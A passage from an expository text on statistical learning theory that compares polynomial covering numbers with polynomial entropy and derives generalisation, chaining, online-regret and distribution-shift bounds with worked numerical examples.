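log N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p

With p = 2 and A = 1, the two assumptions allow the following values of metric entropy.

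| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial covering numbers | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Polynomial entropy | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At ε = 0.01, the smallest cover has at most 10,000 members in the first row. In the second row it may have as many as e^10,000, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Polynomial covering numbers imply polynomial entropy, but the converse is false. The entropy exponent can be any positive number if A is large enough, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any power.

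Papers use nearly the same phrase for two different assumptions. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) uses "polynomial metric entropy" for N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p, although the entropy itself is then only logarithmic in 1/ε. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses "polynomial entropy" for a power bound on log N(ε). Readers need to check whether the bound is on N(ε) or its logarithm, because a theorem that holds under one assumption can fail under the other. For example, the main bound of Doron-Arad and colleagues uses the integral of log₂ N(ε) with respect to ε. With p = 2 and A = 1, this integral is at most 2.9 under polynomial covering numbers. If log N(ε) instead grows like (1/ε)², the integral is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

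Covering numbers grow as precision improves, meaning as ε gets smaller, and the polynomial assumption limits how fast. The threshold class, for example, needs five predictors at ε = 0.1 and 50 at ε = 0.01. Saying that covering numbers "decay polynomially" with precision is therefore another loose expression, because they decay only as ε gets larger.

### Classes with polynomial covering numbers

Any class with finitely many bounded parameters has polynomial covering numbers if its predictions change at most in proportion to changes in the parameters, by the same argument as for linear predictors. The factor of proportionality may vary between inputs. For polynomial entropy, *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that the predictors inherit the exponent of the parameter set even when this factor is unbounded, provided it is well behaved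 on average. Neural networks of a fixed size also have polynomial covering numbers, and *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives an exponent of the order of the number of weights when the layers have bounded norms.

Classes of finite VC dimension also qualify, whether or not they have a convenient set of parameters. If the VC dimension is v, log N(ε) is at most of order v log(A/ε), where the distance between two predictors is their average disagreement. The constants do not depend on the distribution of inputs, which matters when the inputs come from unseen environments. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes a finite dimension of this kind for policies that assign treatments to people.

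### Classes with polynomial entropy only

Some classes are too rich for any finite number of parameters to describe. One example is the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 that are L-Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. More and colleagues prove that if there are d input variables, the metric entropy of this class is at most

log N(ε) ≤ c_d ((1 + LD)/ε)^d

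where D is the diameter of the input space, c_d depends only on d, and the distance is the largest difference over all inputs.

Their proof encodes each function as a list of its values at grid points ε/(8L) apart, each rounded to a multiple of ε/4. Two functions with the same list differ by at most ε everywhere, so a cover needs only one function for each possible list. A function cannot change much between neighbouring points, so once one rounded value is known, the next has at most five possibilities. The number of lists is therefore roughly 5 to the power of the number of grid points, and the metric entropy is proportional to the number of grid points. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and inputs between 0 and 1, there are about 800 points and the bound on the entropy is about 1,300. On a square, there are roughly 800² points and the bound is about a million.

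Smoother functions need fewer grid points. *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) gives the argument for functions with k bounded derivatives. At distance h from a grid point, a polynomial of degree k − 1 approximates such a function with an error of order h^k. An error of ε therefore allows a spacing of order ε^(1/k), so about (1/ε)^(d/k) points are enough. The metric entropy also has this order, as *Sampling, Metric Entropy and Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) states in its account of Kolmogorov's results. The classical reference is Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959).

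The exponent is the input dimension divided by the smoothness. With ten input variables, it is 10 for functions with one bounded derivative, 2 for functions with five, and 0.5 for functions with twenty. An image has thousands of input variables, so the exponent is still very large under ordinary smoothness assumptions. Other restrictions on the functions avoid this. For example, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses a class of functions whose variation is bounded in a sense suited to shallow neural networks. The exponent for this class is at most 2d/(d + 3), which is below 2 for every input dimension d.

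Exponents of this kind were originally used to study compositions of functions rather than learning. According to *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions* (2026), Kolmogorov introduced metric entropy, building on work by Pontrjagin and Schnirelmann. Vitushkin had shown that some smooth functions of several variables are not compositions of equally smooth functions of fewer variables, and Kolmogorov simplified part of the proof by comparing entropies. Equally smooth functions of fewer variables have a smaller exponent, so their compositions cannot produce every function in the class with more variables.

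A few important classes fall between the two assumptions. Periodic analytic functions of one variable, which have a convergent power series around each point, have metric entropy of order log²(1/ε), or about 21 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. For the analogous functions of n complex variables, the order is log^(n+1)(1/ε). Both grow faster than p log(A/ε) for any fixed p, but more slowly than any power of 1/ε. The functions used by Gaussian-kernel learning methods, which measure similarity with a bell-shaped curve, also have entropy bounded by a power of log(1/ε).

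### What A and p measure

When covering numbers are polynomial, p acts as a number of dimensions. Halving ε multiplies the bound on the size of a cover by 2^p, just as halving the side of a cube multiplies the number of cubes needed to fill a p-dimensional box. This p need not equal the number of parameters. A linear predictor may have 1,000 weights, but if all inputs lie in a five-dimensional subspace, only five linear combinations of the weights affect its predictions, and p is 5.

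The constant A measures the size of the class relative to ε. For the linear predictors it is 3BC, so it grows with the permitted size of the weights and inputs. Multiplying B by ten adds 2.3 to the metric entropy for each dimension, or 2,300 for 1,000 dimensions. A matters far more under polynomial entropy. For the Lipschitz class, doubling the Lipschitz constant L roughly doubles A, which multiplies the bound on the entropy by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten input variables.

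A small exponent p is therefore uninformative without A. Any list of K predictors satisfies N(ε) ≤ K/ε, so it has polynomial covering numbers with p = 1 and A = K, however large K is. Assuming that p exists is similarly weak for a neural network, and the size of p log(A/ε) is what matters.

### The role of the distance

A covering number depends on both the class and the distance. The strictest common distance is the largest difference between two predictors over all inputs. Under this distance, the threshold class has no finite cover for any ε below 1, because two different thresholds, however close, give opposite answers for a patient between them. The same class needs only 1/(2ε) predictors when distance is measured by average disagreement.

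A cover that is fine on average can still group together predictors that differ greatly in particular environments. If one hospital has probability 1% under P, two predictors that disagree about every patch there and agree everywhere else are within 0.01 of each other on average. This is acceptable for an average-case guarantee, but a worst-case guarantee needs a cover that works in every environment. Measuring distance by the largest difference over all inputs is sufficient, but often stricter than necessary, because two predictors can disagree about many patches and still have the same error rate in every hospital.

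Measuring the difference between predictors only on the sample avoids some infinite covering numbers. On n patients, thresholds can produce at most n + 1 different sets of labels, so n + 1 predictors are enough to match them all exactly. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) measures distance on the sample and assumes that the same limit on the resulting entropy holds for every sample. But the cover then depends on the data, and the union bound needs a list fixed in advance. Proofs deal with this by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same source.

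The distance can also change which of the two assumptions gives the better bound. If the linear predictors with BC = 1 have a million weights, their metric entropy at ε = 0.1 under the largest difference over all inputs is at most a million times log 30, or 3.4 million. Under the root-mean-square difference, it is at most a constant times (1/ε)², or 100 times that constant, however many weights there are. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, list this 1/ε² law among the standard results on metric entropy. So polynomial entropy, although it is the weaker assumption, can give a much smaller bound at moderate precision. The bound based on the number of weights is smaller only when ε is very small.

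The usefulness of a cover also depends on the loss function, because close predictors must have close losses. Doron-Arad and colleagues measure error by |y − y′|^q, where y is the right answer and y′ is the prediction. Two functions are within ε if their outputs differ by at most ε^(1/q), so the exponent for Lipschitz functions changes from d to d/q. In their setting, the learner predicts one value at a time and then sees the right answer, which always comes from some function in the class. They prove that the total loss over an unlimited number of rounds can stay finite if and only if q > d, which makes the exponent less than 1.

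In reinforcement learning, the class consists of policies. Small differences between policies can add up over an episode, so longer episodes need a finer cover. Wang and colleagues use a precision of 1/(Hn), where H is the length of an episode and n is the number of training environments. The number of environments they require grows with the logarithm of the resulting covering number.

### VC dimension, fat-shattering dimension and Rademacher complexity

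The VC dimension v is another measure of the richness of a class. It applies to predictors with two possible outputs and, unlike a covering number, does not depend on a precision ε. A finite v implies polynomial covering numbers under average disagreement, for every distribution of inputs. Conversely, if a class can label v inputs in every possible way, and the distribution is uniform over these inputs, a standard result from coding theory gives log N(ε) ≥ v/8 for every ε below 1/8. A class of infinite VC dimension therefore cannot have covering numbers that are bounded for all distributions at once, although it may have small ones for a particular distribution.

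For predictors with real-valued outputs, the fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) plays a similar role at a chosen margin γ. It is the largest number of inputs for which one can fix a level at each input such that, for every combination of "above" and "below", some predictor clears all the levels by at least γ in the required directions. A function on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant 1 can rise or fall by 2γ between points that are 2γ apart, so fat(γ) is about 1/(2γ) for this class. Mendelson and Vershynin proved in 2003 that for functions with values between −1 and 1,

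log N(ε) ≤ K · fat(cε) · log(2/ε)

where K and c are universal constants and the distance is the root-mean-square difference under any distribution. If fat(γ) stays bounded as γ shrinks, the class has polynomial covering numbers. If it grows like a power of 1/γ, the class has polynomial entropy with the same exponent, apart from the logarithmic factor.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Assign a random sign ξ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each of n observations Z_i. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class G is

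R = E[ sup_{g∈G} (1/n) Σ ξ_i g(Z_i) ]

A class with one member has complexity 0, because a fixed function has no correlation with random signs on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1. Unlike the VC dimension, R depends on the data.

An inequality due to Dudley bounds this complexity by covering numbers on the sample. In the form used by *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), it is, up to a constant factor,

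R ≤ inf_{α>0} ( α + ∫_α^b sqrt( log N(ε)/n ) dε )

where b is the largest value of ε that matters. The integral adds up the contributions of covers at all precisions, from coarse to fine, and the cut-off α avoids covers that are too fine to be worth their cost. Under polynomial covering numbers, the integral remains finite even with α = 0. Under polynomial entropy, this is guaranteed only if the exponent is below 2.

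Sudakov's lower bound gives an inequality in the other direction. With the root-mean-square difference on the sample as the distance, a universal constant C and n at least 2,

ε · sqrt( log N(ε)/n ) ≤ C · sqrt(log n) · R

for every ε. A class with large covering numbers at a coarse precision must therefore be good at fitting noise. But large covering numbers at a very fine precision are compatible with a small R, because the factor ε on the left makes them count for little.

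## From a polynomial cover to a bound that grows slowly with sample size

To extend the bound for M fixed predictors to an infinite class, one applies it to the members of a cover and then accounts for the distance between any other predictor and the cover member nearest to it.

### The derivation

Suppose the training data come from n environments drawn independently from P, and all losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that losses change at most L times as fast as distance. If two predictors are within ε of each other, their expected losses differ by at most Lε in every environment, and so do their average losses on the data collected there. (This L, without a subscript, is a constant and not a loss.)

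1. Choose an ε-cover of the class before seeing any data. It has N(ε) members.
2. Apply the finite-class bound to the cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member has a generalisation gap of at most sqrt( log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) ).
3. Take any predictor f in the class, and let c be the nearest member of the cover. Replacing f with c changes L_train by at most Lε and L_P by at most Lε, so the gap of f is at most 2Lε larger than the gap of c.

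All predictors in the class therefore satisfy, at the same time,

|L_train(f) − L_P(f)| ≤ 2Lε + sqrt( log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) )

A smaller ε reduces the first term and increases the second. Under polynomial covering numbers, N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p, the second term increases so slowly that ε = 1/n is a convenient choice:

|L_train(f) − L_P(f)| ≤ 2L/n + sqrt( (p log(An) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The numerator p log(An) + log(2/δ) is the complexity term. With p = 50, A = 10, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound takes these values:

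| Environments n | Complexity term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 464 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 579 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 694 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 810 | 0.02 |

The complexity term grows slowly, less than doubling as n increases a thousandfold, while the gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

Fifty dimensions are few for machine learning, but the bound already needs many environments to become small. It is 0.99 for 200 game levels, which is uninformative, and 0.23 for the 5,300 training repositories in the code-completion task. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 142,500 environments, compared with 2,120 for a list of a thousand predictors. Choosing ε more carefully helps only a little. At n = 1,000, the best ε is about 0.015, which lowers the bound from 0.48 to 0.44.

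The derivation depends on four premises.

- *The environments are independent draws from P, and so is the new one.* Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both make this assumption and leave its relaxation to future work.
- *The loss is bounded.* If it can reach B instead of 1, the square-root term is B times as large.
- *The class is fixed in advance.* In their experiments, Li and colleagues train linear classifiers on image features that a network had learned from separate data, which does not affect the bound. If the network had learned its features from the training environments, the class would have to include every set of features it might have learned.
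- *Close predictors have close losses, both in expectation and on the sample.* Average disagreement under P does not guarantee this. Two predictors that disagree on 1% of patients overall may disagree on many more of the patients in a small sample. Proofs that use this distance need the comparison with a second, imaginary sample mentioned earlier.

None of these premises concerns the training method, so the bound holds for any predictor in the class that training produces, including a bad one.

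### How many environments a near-optimal policy needs

A small gap for the whole class also means that the predictor with the lowest training loss is nearly the best on average. Call this predictor f, let g be the predictor with the lowest L_P, and let Δ be the bound on the gap. Then

L_P(f) ≤ L_train(f) + Δ ≤ L_train(g) + Δ ≤ L_P(g) + 2Δ

where the middle step holds because f has the lowest training loss. In the example above, 142,500 environments are therefore enough to come within 0.1 of the best predictor.

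Ye and colleagues apply this argument to reinforcement learning in Theorem 5.1. To measure the distance between two policies, they sum the differences between the policies' action probabilities over all actions, and take the largest such sum across all situations and steps. If two policies are within ε of each other, then with suitably shared random numbers they choose different actions at any given step with probability at most ε/2. The probability that they differ at least once in an episode of H steps is therefore at most Hε/2. Since the total reward in an episode is at most 1, their values also differ by at most Hε/2. Ye and colleagues use the slightly looser bound Hε, which corresponds to L = H.

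They allow a total shortfall of ε and divide it into three equal parts: the gap of the learned policy, the gap of the best policy, and the error from imperfect training. A cover at precision ε/(12H) is fine enough for this. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 2/3, a number of environments of order

log N(ε/(12H)) / ε²

is enough to find a policy whose average value is within ε of the best single policy's. This is an average-case guarantee, not instance-optimality. Repeating the procedure log(1/δ) times and keeping the policy with the highest average value raises the probability to 1 − δ.

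Episode length H has little effect on the number of environments, because it appears only inside the covering number. Under polynomial covering numbers, doubling H adds p log 2 to the metric entropy, which is about 35 when p = 50. With p = 50, A = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 50,000 environments before including the constants in the proof, which multiply this number by roughly 70.

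The choice of policy class matters much more. If the class contains every possible policy for S situations and A actions, its metric entropy is of order HSA, up to a logarithmic factor. A small game with 100 situations, four actions and 20 steps then needs about seven million environments for ε = 0.1, before including constant factors.

The learner must also estimate how well each policy does in the training environments. Ye and colleagues' algorithm estimates the rewards and dynamics of each environment from experience, and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried there. It then picks the policy with the highest average estimated value, runs it for one episode in every environment, and updates the estimates. The number of episodes needed in each environment is of order H²S²A/ε², again up to a logarithmic factor. For the small game, this is 1.6 billion. These are upper bounds, so a practical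 method might need far fewer episodes.

### Error from finite data within each environment

Like the bound for a finite list, the covering bound does not depend on m, the number of observations per environment. Li and colleagues nevertheless bound the error from observations and the error from environments separately, which shows how much each may contribute. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

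L_P(f) ≤ L_train(f) + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3 sqrt( log(2/δ)/(2mn) ) + 3 sqrt( log(2/δ)/(2n) )

where R_mn and R_n are the Rademacher complexities of the class on mn and on n data points. The proof has two steps. The first compares the training loss with the average expected loss in the n training environments. Given those environments, the mn observations are independent, although they come from different laws, and independence is all that the inequality requires. The second step compares the average over the n environments with the expected loss in a new one.

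With five hospitals, 100,000 patches from each, and δ = 0.025, the sampling term is 0.006 for observations and 1.99 for hospitals, ignoring the dependence between patches from the same slide. The first step alone would give a useful guarantee for new patients at the same five hospitals, at least for a simple class, but the second step gives no guarantee for a sixth hospital.

Since R_n is normally larger than R_mn, the theorem suggests that a learner should use a simpler class to perform well in new environments. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on six image benchmarks, varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that effectively makes the class smaller. The best strength was always greater for unseen environments than for new images from the training environments. They also compared choosing the strength automatically by holding out whole environments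 with doing so by holding out random images. With one set of features, holding out whole environments raised accuracy on photographs from unseen wildlife cameras from 38.8% to 45.4%, but on some of the other benchmarks it made almost no difference. An upper bound cannot establish that simpler classes do better, but these results are what one would expect if the number of environments limits how complex a class the data can support.

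The environment term can be much smaller if environments are alike. Wang and colleagues note that Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, can replace the inequality used above. Let v be the largest variance, over predictors in the cover, of the average loss in a randomly drawn environment, and let C be the complexity term. The bound becomes

2L/n + sqrt( 2vC/n ) + C/(3n)

If the standard deviation between environments is ten percentage points and each environment supplies plenty of data, v is about 0.01. In the example with p = 50, the bound then falls from 0.48 to 0.25 at n = 1,000, and from 0.17 to 0.05 at n = 10,000. But using this bound requires knowing v or having enough environments to estimate it.

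Reinforcement learning from recorded data has a second source of error that more environments do not remove. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 5.5 bounds the shortfall from the best average policy by

7 sqrt( 2 log(6N(1/(Hn))/δ) / n ) + (2/n) Σ U_i

where U_i is the total uncertainty about rewards and dynamics along the path that the best policy takes in environment i. The first term is the covering argument again. A cover at precision 1/(Hn) makes the cost of moving to the nearest member 2/n. As written, this term is right if the total reward in an episode is at most 1. If each step can pay up to 1, values range from 0 to H and the term needs a factor of H.

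The second term is an average over environments, so it does not shrink as n grows. Wang and colleagues' method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its value estimates, to avoid actions that look good only because the record contains few examples of them. The resulting errors all have the same sign, so they do not cancel across environments. When the record covers every environment well, and rewards and dynamics have a simple linear form, the total error is of order 1/√n + 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes per environment. In the supervised case, the noise within environments cancels when averaged across them, and it contributes a term of order 1/√(mn).

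Wang and colleagues also state a bound for a second algorithm that has no covering number. Its first term is 10H sqrt( log(number of actions) / n ). This bound cannot hold in general. Suppose each environment leads the agent to one of a billion equally likely rooms, where one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A policy that knows the right lever in every room has value 1. After 100,000 environments, nearly every new environment leads to a room the learner has not seen, so the learner can only guess and falls short by about 0.5. With two steps per episode (H = 2), the stated bound is about 0.05 plus an uncertainty term that is negligible with enough data. The metric entropy of the policy class accounts for the billion separate facts the learner would need. A bound without it might hold if the best policy met the same situations in every environment.

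### One cover under polynomial entropy

Under the weaker assumption of polynomial entropy, log N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p, choosing ε = 1/n no longer works. The metric entropy could then be as large as (An)^p, and for p ≥ 1 the bound would not shrink at all as n grew. A coarser cover is necessary. Leaving out constants and δ, the bound is

ε + sqrt( ε^(−p) / n )

The two terms are equal when ε^(1 + p/2) = n^(−1/2), so the best ε is of order n^(−1/(2+p)), and the gap is of the same order.

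This rate is n^(−1/3) for p = 1 and n^(−1/12) for p = 10. Halving the gap takes 2^(2+p) times as many environments, which is 8 times for p = 1 and 4,096 times for p = 10. Under polynomial covering numbers, it takes slightly more than four times as many for any p.

### Chaining

A single fine cover gives a loose bound because the union bound treats its members as unrelated, even though many are close neighbours. If two predictors' losses differ by at most ε on every observation, their gaps typically differ by an amount of order ε/√n, much less than the 1/√n by which each gap may fluctuate.

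Chaining takes advantage of this by using many covers at once. Dudley developed the idea in 1967 to study the continuity of random processes. Choose covers at precisions 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and write ε_k = 2^(−k) for the k-th. For any predictor f, let c_k be the nearest member of the k-th cover. The path from c_0 to f goes through c_1, c_2 and so on, and each step from c_(k−1) to c_k has length at most 3ε_k. There are at most N(ε_k)² possible steps at level k. Applying the union bound to these steps shows that level k adds an error of order

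ε_k · sqrt( log N(ε_k) / n )

Summing over the levels gives Dudley's integral from the previous section. The path can stop at a precision ε, and the remaining distance adds an error of order ε.

Under polynomial entropy, the contribution of level k is proportional to 2^(k(p/2 − 1))/√n, so the result depends on whether p is below or above 2.

- For p < 2, the contributions shrink from one level to the next. The coarsest covers dominate, and the total is of order n^(−1/2).
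- For p = 2, every level contributes the same amount. About ½ log₂ n levels are needed before the remaining distance is below 1/√n, so the total is of order n^(−1/2) log n.
- For p > 2, the contributions grow and the finest cover dominates. The best place to stop is at ε = n^(−1/p), and the gap is of this order.

The following table compares the two methods at n = 1,000,000, leaving out all constants.

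| Exponent p | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Chaining also improves the rate under polynomial covering numbers. The sum over levels converges, so for a fixed A the gap is of order sqrt(p/n), with no log n. The slow growth of the complexity term therefore comes from using a single cover, at least for this kind of bound.

In practice, however, the constants matter more than the logarithm. The usual textbook version of Dudley's bound has a factor of 12, and moving from Rademacher complexity to the gap contributes another factor of 2. In the example with p = 50 and A = 10, chaining with these constants bounds the expected gap by about 0.30 at n = 1,000,000, whereas the single cover gave 0.02. Chaining gives the smaller bound only when n has more than 1,600 digits. Under polynomial entropy with p = 1 and A = 1, chaining with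 the same constants gives the smaller bound from about 270 million environments. Sharper constants would lower these figures, but chaining is mainly useful for showing which rates are possible.

### Faster rates for squared loss

The excess loss, which is the learner's expected loss minus that of the best predictor in the class, can shrink faster than the gap. In *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013) prove this for squared error with outcomes between 0 and 1. Their results are for n independent observations from a single distribution. If the learner uses one observation from each environment, these observations are independent draws from the pooled distribution, so the results apply with n equal to the number of environments.

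Under polynomial covering numbers with exponent v, the excess loss is at most of order

(v/n) log(en/v)

For v = 50 and n = 1,000,000, this rate is about 0.0005 before constants, much less than the 0.02 from the covering argument. Rakhlin and colleagues give an example of a class of dimension v for which no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable.

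Under polynomial entropy, the rate depends on p in a similar way to before.

| Exponent | Best prediction rule outside the class | Best prediction rule in the class |
|---|---|---|
| p < 2 | n^(−2/(2+p)) | n^(−2/(2+p)) |
| p = 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | n^(−1/2) |
| p > 2 | n^(−1/p) | n^(−2/(2+p)) |

The best prediction rule gives the average outcome for each input. Below p = 2, the rate is the same whether or not the class contains this rule. Above p = 2, the upper bound is worse when the class does not contain it. Rakhlin and colleagues construct classes for which no method can beat n^(−1/(p−1)), which confirms that the two cases differ for p > 4. For p between 2 and 4, this lower bound is too weak to show a difference.

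The method behind these rates divides the data into three parts. It uses the first to build a cover and split the class into cells around the cover's members, the second to find the best-fitting predictor in each cell, and the third to choose weights for combining these predictors. A simpler method would combine the centres of the cells directly, but this achieves only the rate n^(−1/(p+1)) when the best rule is outside the class. If the best rule is in the class, a centre at distance ε from it has an excess loss of ε², but if it is outside, moving a distance ε away from the best available predictor can increase the squared error by an amount proportional to ε. A coarse cover therefore causes a much larger error in the second case, which searching within each cell avoids.

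### Cumulative loss

In online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, a natural measure is the total loss over n rounds. "Grows slowly with sample size" can describe this total as well as the complexity term. The total's growth rate depends on the setting.

If the learner's excess loss in each round equalled the covering bound on the gap, the total in the example with p = 50 would grow roughly like √n and reach nearly 40,000 after a million rounds. Better results are possible if the class contains the target.

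Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, obtain logarithmic growth for a language model that learns from several teacher models. In each round, a randomly chosen teacher supplies responses of H tokens (words or parts of words). The target is a weighted average of the teachers' distributions over responses, and the regret is the total divergence of the student from this target over T rounds. The student predicts with a weighted mixture of the policies in a cover, and gives more weight to those that assigned higher probability to past responses. If the target belongs to the class, the expected regret is at most

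H log N(ε) + THε

The first term is easiest to see for H = 1. The mixture starts with weight 1/N(ε) on each policy in the cover, so it assigns the whole sequence of responses at least 1/N(ε) times the probability that any single policy assigns it. The mixture's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of the best policy in the cover by at most log N(ε), for any number of rounds. The second term accounts for the distance between the target and the nearest policy in the cover. The bound has no square root because the argument compares probabilities directly, without bounding the deviation of each policy's average loss.

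With d parameters and ε = 1/T, the bound becomes H(d log(1 + BT) + 1), where B depends on the size of the parameter space and how quickly log-probabilities change with the parameters. For H = 1, d = 50 and B = 10, the regret is at most 462 after a thousand rounds and 807 after a million. These numbers are almost the same as the complexity term in the first table, but here they bound the total regret, so the average regret per round is at most about 0.0008 after a million rounds.

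Under polynomial entropy, the same bound grows like a power of T. Minimising ε^(−p) + Tε gives ε of order T^(−1/(p+1)) and a total of order T^(p/(p+1)). For p = 2, the total is of order T^(2/3).

The total can even stay constant in the setting of Doron-Arad and colleagues, where some function in the class gives every right answer exactly. They assume nothing about where the inputs come from, so an adversary may choose them. The loss must satisfy an approximate triangle inequality with a constant c, which is 1 for absolute error and 2 for squared error. If N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p, the total loss over any number of rounds is at most

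4cp( log₂ A + 1/ln 2 )

apart from an arbitrarily small extra amount. For p = 50, A = 10 and c = 1, this is 953, whether there are a thousand rounds or a billion.

The proof follows the set of functions that are still consistent with the answers so far. If two possible answers in the next round differ by a loss of γ, functions that give the first are at least γ away from functions that give the second. At any precision below γ/(2c), no member of a cover can be close to functions of both kinds, so the cover splits into two parts, one of which has at most half the members. At least one of the two answers keeps at most half the members over at least half of this range of precisions, so it reduces the integral of log₂ N(ε) by at least γ/(4c). The integral starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, which limits the sum of such differences along some sequence of answers. A 2023 theorem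 by Attias and colleagues turns this limit into a bound on the learner's total loss.

| Setting | Growth of the bound | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers from a function in the class, p = 50, A = 10 | constant | 953 | 953 |
| Logarithmic loss, target in the class, d = 50, B = 10, H = 1 | log n | 462 | 807 |
| Logarithmic loss, polynomial entropy with p = 2, A = 1, H = 1 | n^(2/3) | 189 | 18,900 |

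A bound on total loss does not guarantee low loss in any particular environment. If a system moves to a new hospital, most of the 953 units of loss could occur on its first patients there. The assumption of exact answers is also strong, since it rules out noise and requires one function to be right in every hospital.

The integral gives only an upper bound on difficulty. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a class for which the integral is infinite but the total loss is finite. For Lipschitz functions of d variables with loss |y − y′|^q, however, the integral and the total loss are both finite exactly when q > d. When q = d, the total loss over n rounds grows like log n, and when q < d, it grows at least as fast as n^(1−q/d). With ten variables and squared error, the total grows at least as fast as n^0.8, so the average loss per round falls no faster than n^(−0.2), and halving it takes at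 least 32 times as many rounds.

The learner's error still tends to zero in these harder cases. Doron-Arad and colleagues give a simple method that predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest values consistent with past answers. Its error exceeds ε in at most (8L/ε)^d rounds, where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the number of variables. For d = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 10^19 rounds.

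## When the test environments come from a different distribution

Suppose a health service trains a predictor on hospitals that volunteered, 5% of which are rural, and then installs it in a group of hospitals of which half are rural. What matters now is L_Q(f) = E_{e∼Q}[L_e(f)], the expected loss under the new distribution Q. It has two parts:

L_Q(f) = L_P(f) + [ L_Q(f) − L_P(f) ]

Covering numbers help to bound L_P(f). The shift term in brackets depends on how P and Q differ, and no assumption about covering numbers limits it. For example, a class with only one predictor has N(ε) = 1 at every precision. If P produces only adult hospitals, where this predictor is right about every patient, and Q produces only children's hospitals, where it is wrong about every patient, then L_P(f) = 0 and L_Q(f) = 1.

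More environments from P do not reduce the shift term either. In the earlier example with p = 50, the bound on the generalisation gap falls from 0.48 to 0.02 as n grows from a thousand to a million. If the shift term is 0.3, the bound for Q falls from 0.78 to 0.32 and cannot go below 0.3. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) makes the general point that no predictor can have a guarantee if training and test environments may differ arbitrarily. A bound on L_Q(f) therefore needs an assumption about how Q relates to P.

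### Comparing probabilities

One such premise is that no environment is more than κ times as likely under Q as under P. Losses are never negative, so each environment then adds at most κ times as much to L_Q(f) as to L_P(f), and

L_Q(f) ≤ κ L_P(f)

Rural hospitals are ten times as common under Q in the example, so κ = 10. An average error rate of 0.02 under P can rise to at most 0.20 under Q, and it reaches 0.20 if the predictor has an error rate of 0.4 in rural hospitals and makes no errors elsewhere. The same factor applies to a guarantee that covers most environments. If the loss is too high in a fraction γ of environments under P, it is too high in at most a fraction κγ under Q.

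*Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) proves the analogous bound for individual observations. It also states the converse, that if the loss of every predictor in a class is at most κ times larger, then the density ratio is at most κ. The converse needs a rich class, because a class whose only member is always right satisfies the loss condition for any two distributions, however large their density ratio.

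The bound multiplies the loss by κ, so it is useful only when L_P(f) is already small. With an average error rate of 0.25 and κ = 10, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A different bound adds a fixed amount instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average of log(Q(e)/P(e)) over environments drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For losses between 0 and 1, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, use the inequality

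L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + sqrt( KL/2 )

The proof starts from a result of Donsker and Varadhan, which states that for any λ > 0,

λ L_Q(f) ≤ KL + log E_{e∼P}[ exp(λ L_e(f)) ]

Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the logarithm is at most λ L_P(f) + λ²/8. Dividing by λ bounds the extra loss by KL/λ + λ/8, which is smallest at λ = sqrt(8·KL), where it equals sqrt(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.1 therefore adds at most 0.22 to the loss, and a divergence of 2 or more makes the bound uninformative. For the health service, the divergence is 0.83, so the extra loss is at most 0.64.

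Both κ and the KL divergence are infinite if Q can produce, even rarely, an environment that P cannot. Suppose Q is the same as P except that 1% of hospitals are children's hospitals, which P never produces. The loss can rise by at most 0.01, but neither bound gives any guarantee. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of environments. The extra loss cannot exceed it, and in this example it is 0.01. But total variation is 1 when P and Q have no environments in common, as when a robot moves from simulation to the physical world, even if the simulation is nearly perfect.

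### Comparing distances

To benefit from a nearly perfect simulation, a bound has to take account of how similar environments are. The Wasserstein distance W(P,Q) does this. If we think of P as a pile of sand spread over the space of environments, W(P,Q) is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel to form Q. If L_e(f) changes at most L times as fast as the distance between environments, then

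L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + L·W(P,Q)

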